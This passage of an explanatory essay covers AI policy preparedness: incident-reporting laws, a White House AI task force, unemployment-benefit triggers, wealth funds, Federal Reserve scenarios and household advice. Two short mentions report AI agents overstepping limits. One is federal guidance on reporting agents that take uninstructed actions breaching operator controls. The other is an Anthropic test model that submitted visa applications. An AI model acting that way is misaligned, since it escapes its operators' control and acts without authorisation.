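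Incident reports let officials learn what went wrong at one company while others can still avoid the same mistake. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, so a developer may have to deal with several states at once.

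Companies can also report voluntarily to the federal government. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, guidance published on 16 October 2026 invites them to tell NIST and the National Security Agency when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's controls. The guidance also covers near-misses, which could be especially useful. If a company had thirty near-misses for every accident, officials who heard about both would have 31 times as many cases to learn from as from accidents alone. But a company that reports honestly may look more dangerous than one that stays silent, so the number of voluntary reports will be a poor measure of risk.

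Audits can help with this by checking whether a company followed its own rules and kept accurate records, whereas testing shows what a model can do. California's law does not require an outside audit, and the federal guidance recommends one but is not binding. A good audit result may also mean little if the company's rules are weak.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, fine its developer, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, more than five years after the Commission proposed the law. California's law took effect about a year after it was introduced, but it gives officials no comparable power to withdraw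 a model.

### The White House Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Five days earlier, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), he had signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" in many official documents. The force's name therefore does not refer to superintelligence in the usual sense.

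Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Force with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office and a senior Pentagon technology official. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members. The Force is to coordinate federal work on keeping America's lead in AI. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it has 120 days to describe the risks, the opportunities and the government's proper role. It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

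*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts the 120 days from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, so the deadline would fall around 12 February 2027. The Force asked the president's science advisers for a study of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of AI models. One of its leaders is to build a reporting system that would warn the government early of break-ins and other failures. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

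The Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate corrections, but no new laws or rules came up at the first meeting. For now the government would have to rely on its existing powers, which the Force is expected to review. The Justice Department has formed a task force to coordinate its own AI cases. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force as the department's main contact with Clayton's group.

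The science advisers' study does not cover jobs. The Mint opinion article *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* argues that Washington should give displaced workers as much attention as AI-enabled threats. It recommends starting with community colleges, and it cites the towns that lost factory jobs after trade with China expanded as a warning of the harm neglect can do.

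### Income support authorised in advance

A legislature can decide now who will receive support in a crisis, how much they will get and which statistic will trigger the payments. It would then not have to agree on a law during the crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* recommends such emergency tools, along with real-time labour-market monitoring.

The offices that pay unemployment benefits have to be ready too. In the United States, each state runs its own unemployment insurance. During the 2020 pandemic, Congress added a flat $600 to every recipient's weekly benefit, largely because old state computer systems could not quickly calculate a different supplement for each worker. As a result, some people received more than they had earned at work. A government could upgrade such systems years before it knew whether the next wave of claims would come from AI or an ordinary recession.

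Automatic support already exists on a small scale. Since 1970 the American Extended Benefits programme has paid extra weeks of unemployment benefit when a state's unemployment is both high and well above its level in earlier years. By December 2026 there were many proposals for helping workers through an AI transition, including a report from a task force run by SCSP and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

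### What an unemployment trigger would catch

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a trigger for sending money to households early in a recession. Payments would start when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest value in the past year. Averaging over three months keeps one odd reading from starting the payments.

Suppose unemployment has been steady at 4%, and AI then causes layoffs that raise it by 0.3 points a month. The first three readings are 4.3%, 4.6% and 4.9%. The three-month average rises to 4.1%, then 4.3%, then 4.6%, so the third month's figures trigger support. Other kinds of disruption give different results.

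| What happens, starting from 4% unemployment | Measured unemployment | Does support start? |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs raise the rate by 0.3 points a month | 4.9% after three months | Yes |
| The rate rises steadily by 0.4 points a year | 8% after ten years | No |
| Unemployment rises by 8 points in occupations with 5% of the workforce | 4.4% | No |
| Of every 100 people in the labour force, two lose their jobs and stop looking for work | 4.1% | No |
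| For every 100 people in the labour force, one newcomer starts looking for work and nobody loses a job | 5.0% | Yes, a false alarm |

The second row is the most worrying for a gradual transition. The trigger compares current unemployment only with the past year's, so unemployment can double without setting it off. In the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, unemployment rises by about 0.8 points by 2030. If that rise were spread evenly over two years, support would not start. The trigger also doesn't count people who keep a job but take a large pay cut.

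The fourth row looks odd because the unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. With 96 people employed and four unemployed, the rate is 4%. If two of the workers lose their jobs and retire early, four of the remaining 98 people are unemployed, and the rate rises only to about 4.1%.

Applied to past data, the rule gives a signal near the start of every American recession since 1970. It also gave what looks like a false alarm in July 2024, when the three-month average rose to 4.13%, 0.53 points above its low, partly because more people had started looking for work. No recession followed. An ordinary recession would also set off the trigger. Paying support would still make sense then, because unemployed people need money however they lost their jobs, but introducing a tax on AI would not.

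Another problem is that the trigger would switch off even if the jobs never came back. Suppose unemployment jumps from 4% to 8% and stays there. After little more than a year, the lowest rate of the past year is also 8%, so the trigger's condition is no longer met. Extended Benefits had this problem after the 2007–2009 recession. Unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer well above its level two years earlier, so Congress let states compare it with the level three years earlier instead. Support for AI-related job losses therefore needs a separate rule for when it ends, such as when unemployment returns to near its old rate.

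A second trigger could detect the slow rise in unemployment. If support also started when unemployment was one point above its five-year low, a rise of 0.4 points a year would set it off after two and a half years. The share of working-age people with jobs would reflect people who had stopped looking for work. Figures for each occupation would show concentrated losses, though they are less reliable because they come from smaller samples.

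Each added trigger brings more false alarms, and their cost depends on who receives the money. An extra $300 a month for seven million unemployed people costs $2.1 billion a month. The same amount for 260 million adults costs $78 billion. A government can reasonably let a sensitive trigger start payments to the unemployed, and ask for stronger evidence before starting the broader payments.

### Taxes and public funds that do not depend on wages

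In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the owners of capital receive nearly all the extra output. Revenue from a fixed tax on wages would then stay about the same, even though more people would need support, and would fall only if total wages fell.

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes relying more on taxes on capital and creating a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share of the growth from AI. The finance ministry would tax profits, dividends or capital gains more heavily, or put money into the fund. Owners can move capital abroad more easily than workers can move, so a country that acts alone may raise less than it expects. OpenAI has an interest in the proposal, because a fund that buys shares in AI companies would support their value.

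Such a fund takes a long time to become useful. Alaska created one from its oil revenue in 1976 and paid the first dividend to residents in 1982. If the American government invested $50 billion a year for ten years and earned 5% a year after inflation, the fund would hold about $630 billion. Paying out 4% of that annually would give 340 million people about $74 each a year.

If the fund's AI shares did ten times as well as this, the payment would be about $740, still far too little to live on. The fund has some value as insurance because it pays most in futures where the owners of AI companies do very well, which may also be the futures where workers do badly. But it cannot replace income support within ten years unless the government puts in much more money or takes large stakes in AI companies at a low price.

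### The Federal Reserve's contingency work

Kevin Warsh, the chairman of America's Federal Reserve, told a conference in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 that the central bank's staff were modelling how AI might change the economy. The Standard's *Fed's Warsh says emerging technologies to have 'significant impact'* describes a best case in which productivity rises, workers and owners share the gains, and the country stays close to full employment. Other scenarios include higher unemployment and a slowdown after investments in AI disappoint. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, also reports a scenario involving attacks on critical infrastructure.

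Warsh stressed that the scenarios were illustrations and not predictions. "We can't know the future and ought not to pretend otherwise," he said, according to Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy*. The British government took a similar approach in its scenarios. A full contingency plan would also state what the Federal Reserve would do in each case and what evidence would make it act.

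The Federal Reserve's main tool, the interest rate, is poorly suited to some of these cases. Lower rates encourage spending and hiring across the economy, but they cannot restore demand for a particular occupation that AI has taken over. AI can also create reasons both to raise rates and to lower them. Mint reports that investors expected higher rates in 2026 partly because spending on AI was adding to demand. If companies were rapidly building data centres while laying off office workers, the Fed might face rising prices and rising unemployment together. Lower rates would then help with unemployment but worsen inflation, and other parts of government would have to support the people who had lost their jobs.

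### "We Must Act Now" and the case for waiting

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement called "We Must Act Now", organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The statement is four sentences long, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). It warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It asks leaders to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

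Nearly 2,000 people signed the statement within days. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists signatories as politically different as Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson. They could agree partly because the statement recommends no particular tax, benefit or regulation. Fortune (2026) describes the statement as an admission that economists are working without the information they need.

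Korinek gives the best reason to begin anyway. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), he points out that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so waiting for certainty would mean acting too late. He was on leave at Anthropic when he wrote this. The signatories also included executives of AI companies, who stand to gain if people believe that AI will change everything.

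Economists disagreed about how AI would affect jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, taken a month earlier. Eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five a net loss and three a net gain. These results are consistent with the statement, which describes what may happen. But given this disagreement, a government would be unwise to build its whole employment policy around mass unemployment.

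Acting early also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues point out that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Regulation can also protect large companies from competition. A compliance cost of $5 million is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. California reduces this problem by applying its stricter requirements only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Poorly designed rules can obstruct people who use AI for defence, and can deter researchers from attempting inventions, a loss that nobody can measure.

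Xavier discusses what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma." Acting early may lock in weak or badly aimed rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to harm. The EU AI Act illustrates the risk of acting early. The Commission's 2021 draft classified AI mainly by its use, such as sorting job applications, and lawmakers had to add most of the rules for general-purpose models during later negotiations.

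A rule can also go out of date after it becomes law. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup>. If the computing power needed for a model of given quality falls by two thirds each year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a developer could match today's 10<sup>26</sup> model in three years with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, which is below both thresholds. Xavier adds that models improve through later training and more computing time when they answer, so a rule based only on the scale of training is probably incomplete. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, which is a sensible precaution.

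These drawbacks are a stronger argument against detailed rules than against testing, reporting or better benefit systems. Trained evaluators can study whatever kind of AI appears, and an emergency benefit costs little until something triggers it. Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction, but warn that the argument for preparedness, taken to extremes, could justify almost any amount of spending. A legislature can set an expiry date for a rule that might fit the wrong future, so that supporters have to defend the rule again with newer evidence.

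### What households can do

Families have much less evidence to go on than governments, because no study has followed people through a transition like this one. The closest research concerns workers who lost their jobs for other reasons. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) examined experienced workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers were shrinking. Several years later, they still earned about 25% less than they would otherwise have earned. Losing a long-held job can therefore reduce earnings for years, even when other jobs exist.

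Savings help mainly by giving people who lose their jobs more time to find work or retrain. A household that spends $4,000 a month and receives $1,800 in benefits has to find $2,200 elsewhere. Savings of $6,600 would cover that gap for three months, long enough to avoid taking the first bad offer. Covering it during a two-year course would take $52,800. Money for the next few months' rent is safer in a bank account than in shares, including shares in AI companies bought as a hedge against losing a job to AI. In one of the Federal Reserve's scenarios, disappointing returns on AI drag down the whole stock market.

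The evidence on retraining is somewhat encouraging. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined more than 200 studies of government employment programmes, including training. The average effect on employment was close to zero at first but became more positive two to three years after the programmes ended, especially for those that built skills. But these programmes prepared people for jobs that continued to exist. If AI changes an occupation every year, a skill might lose its value before it helps someone find work. A short course that an employer has asked for is less risky than a long one for a supposedly "AI-proof" career. It also seems sensible for workers to learn where AI fails in their own work, since the consultants in the Boston experiment did worse with GPT-4 than without it on tasks beyond its abilities.

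Advice about careers is the least reliable. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than humans. Nearly ten years later, American hospitals were still struggling to hire enough radiologists. This is only one mistake, and AI has improved enormously since 2016, but knowing which tasks AI can do is not enough to predict how many people employers will want. Manual trades are not certain to be safe either. They do well in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario partly because its calculations leave out advanced robots.

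A student who starts a medical degree in 2026 may finish specialist training around 2040. Based on the Forecasting Research Institute panel's figures, the chance that AGI will have arrived by 2039 is about 20%. Giving up medicine for that reason alone would mean planning a career around the less likely outcome.
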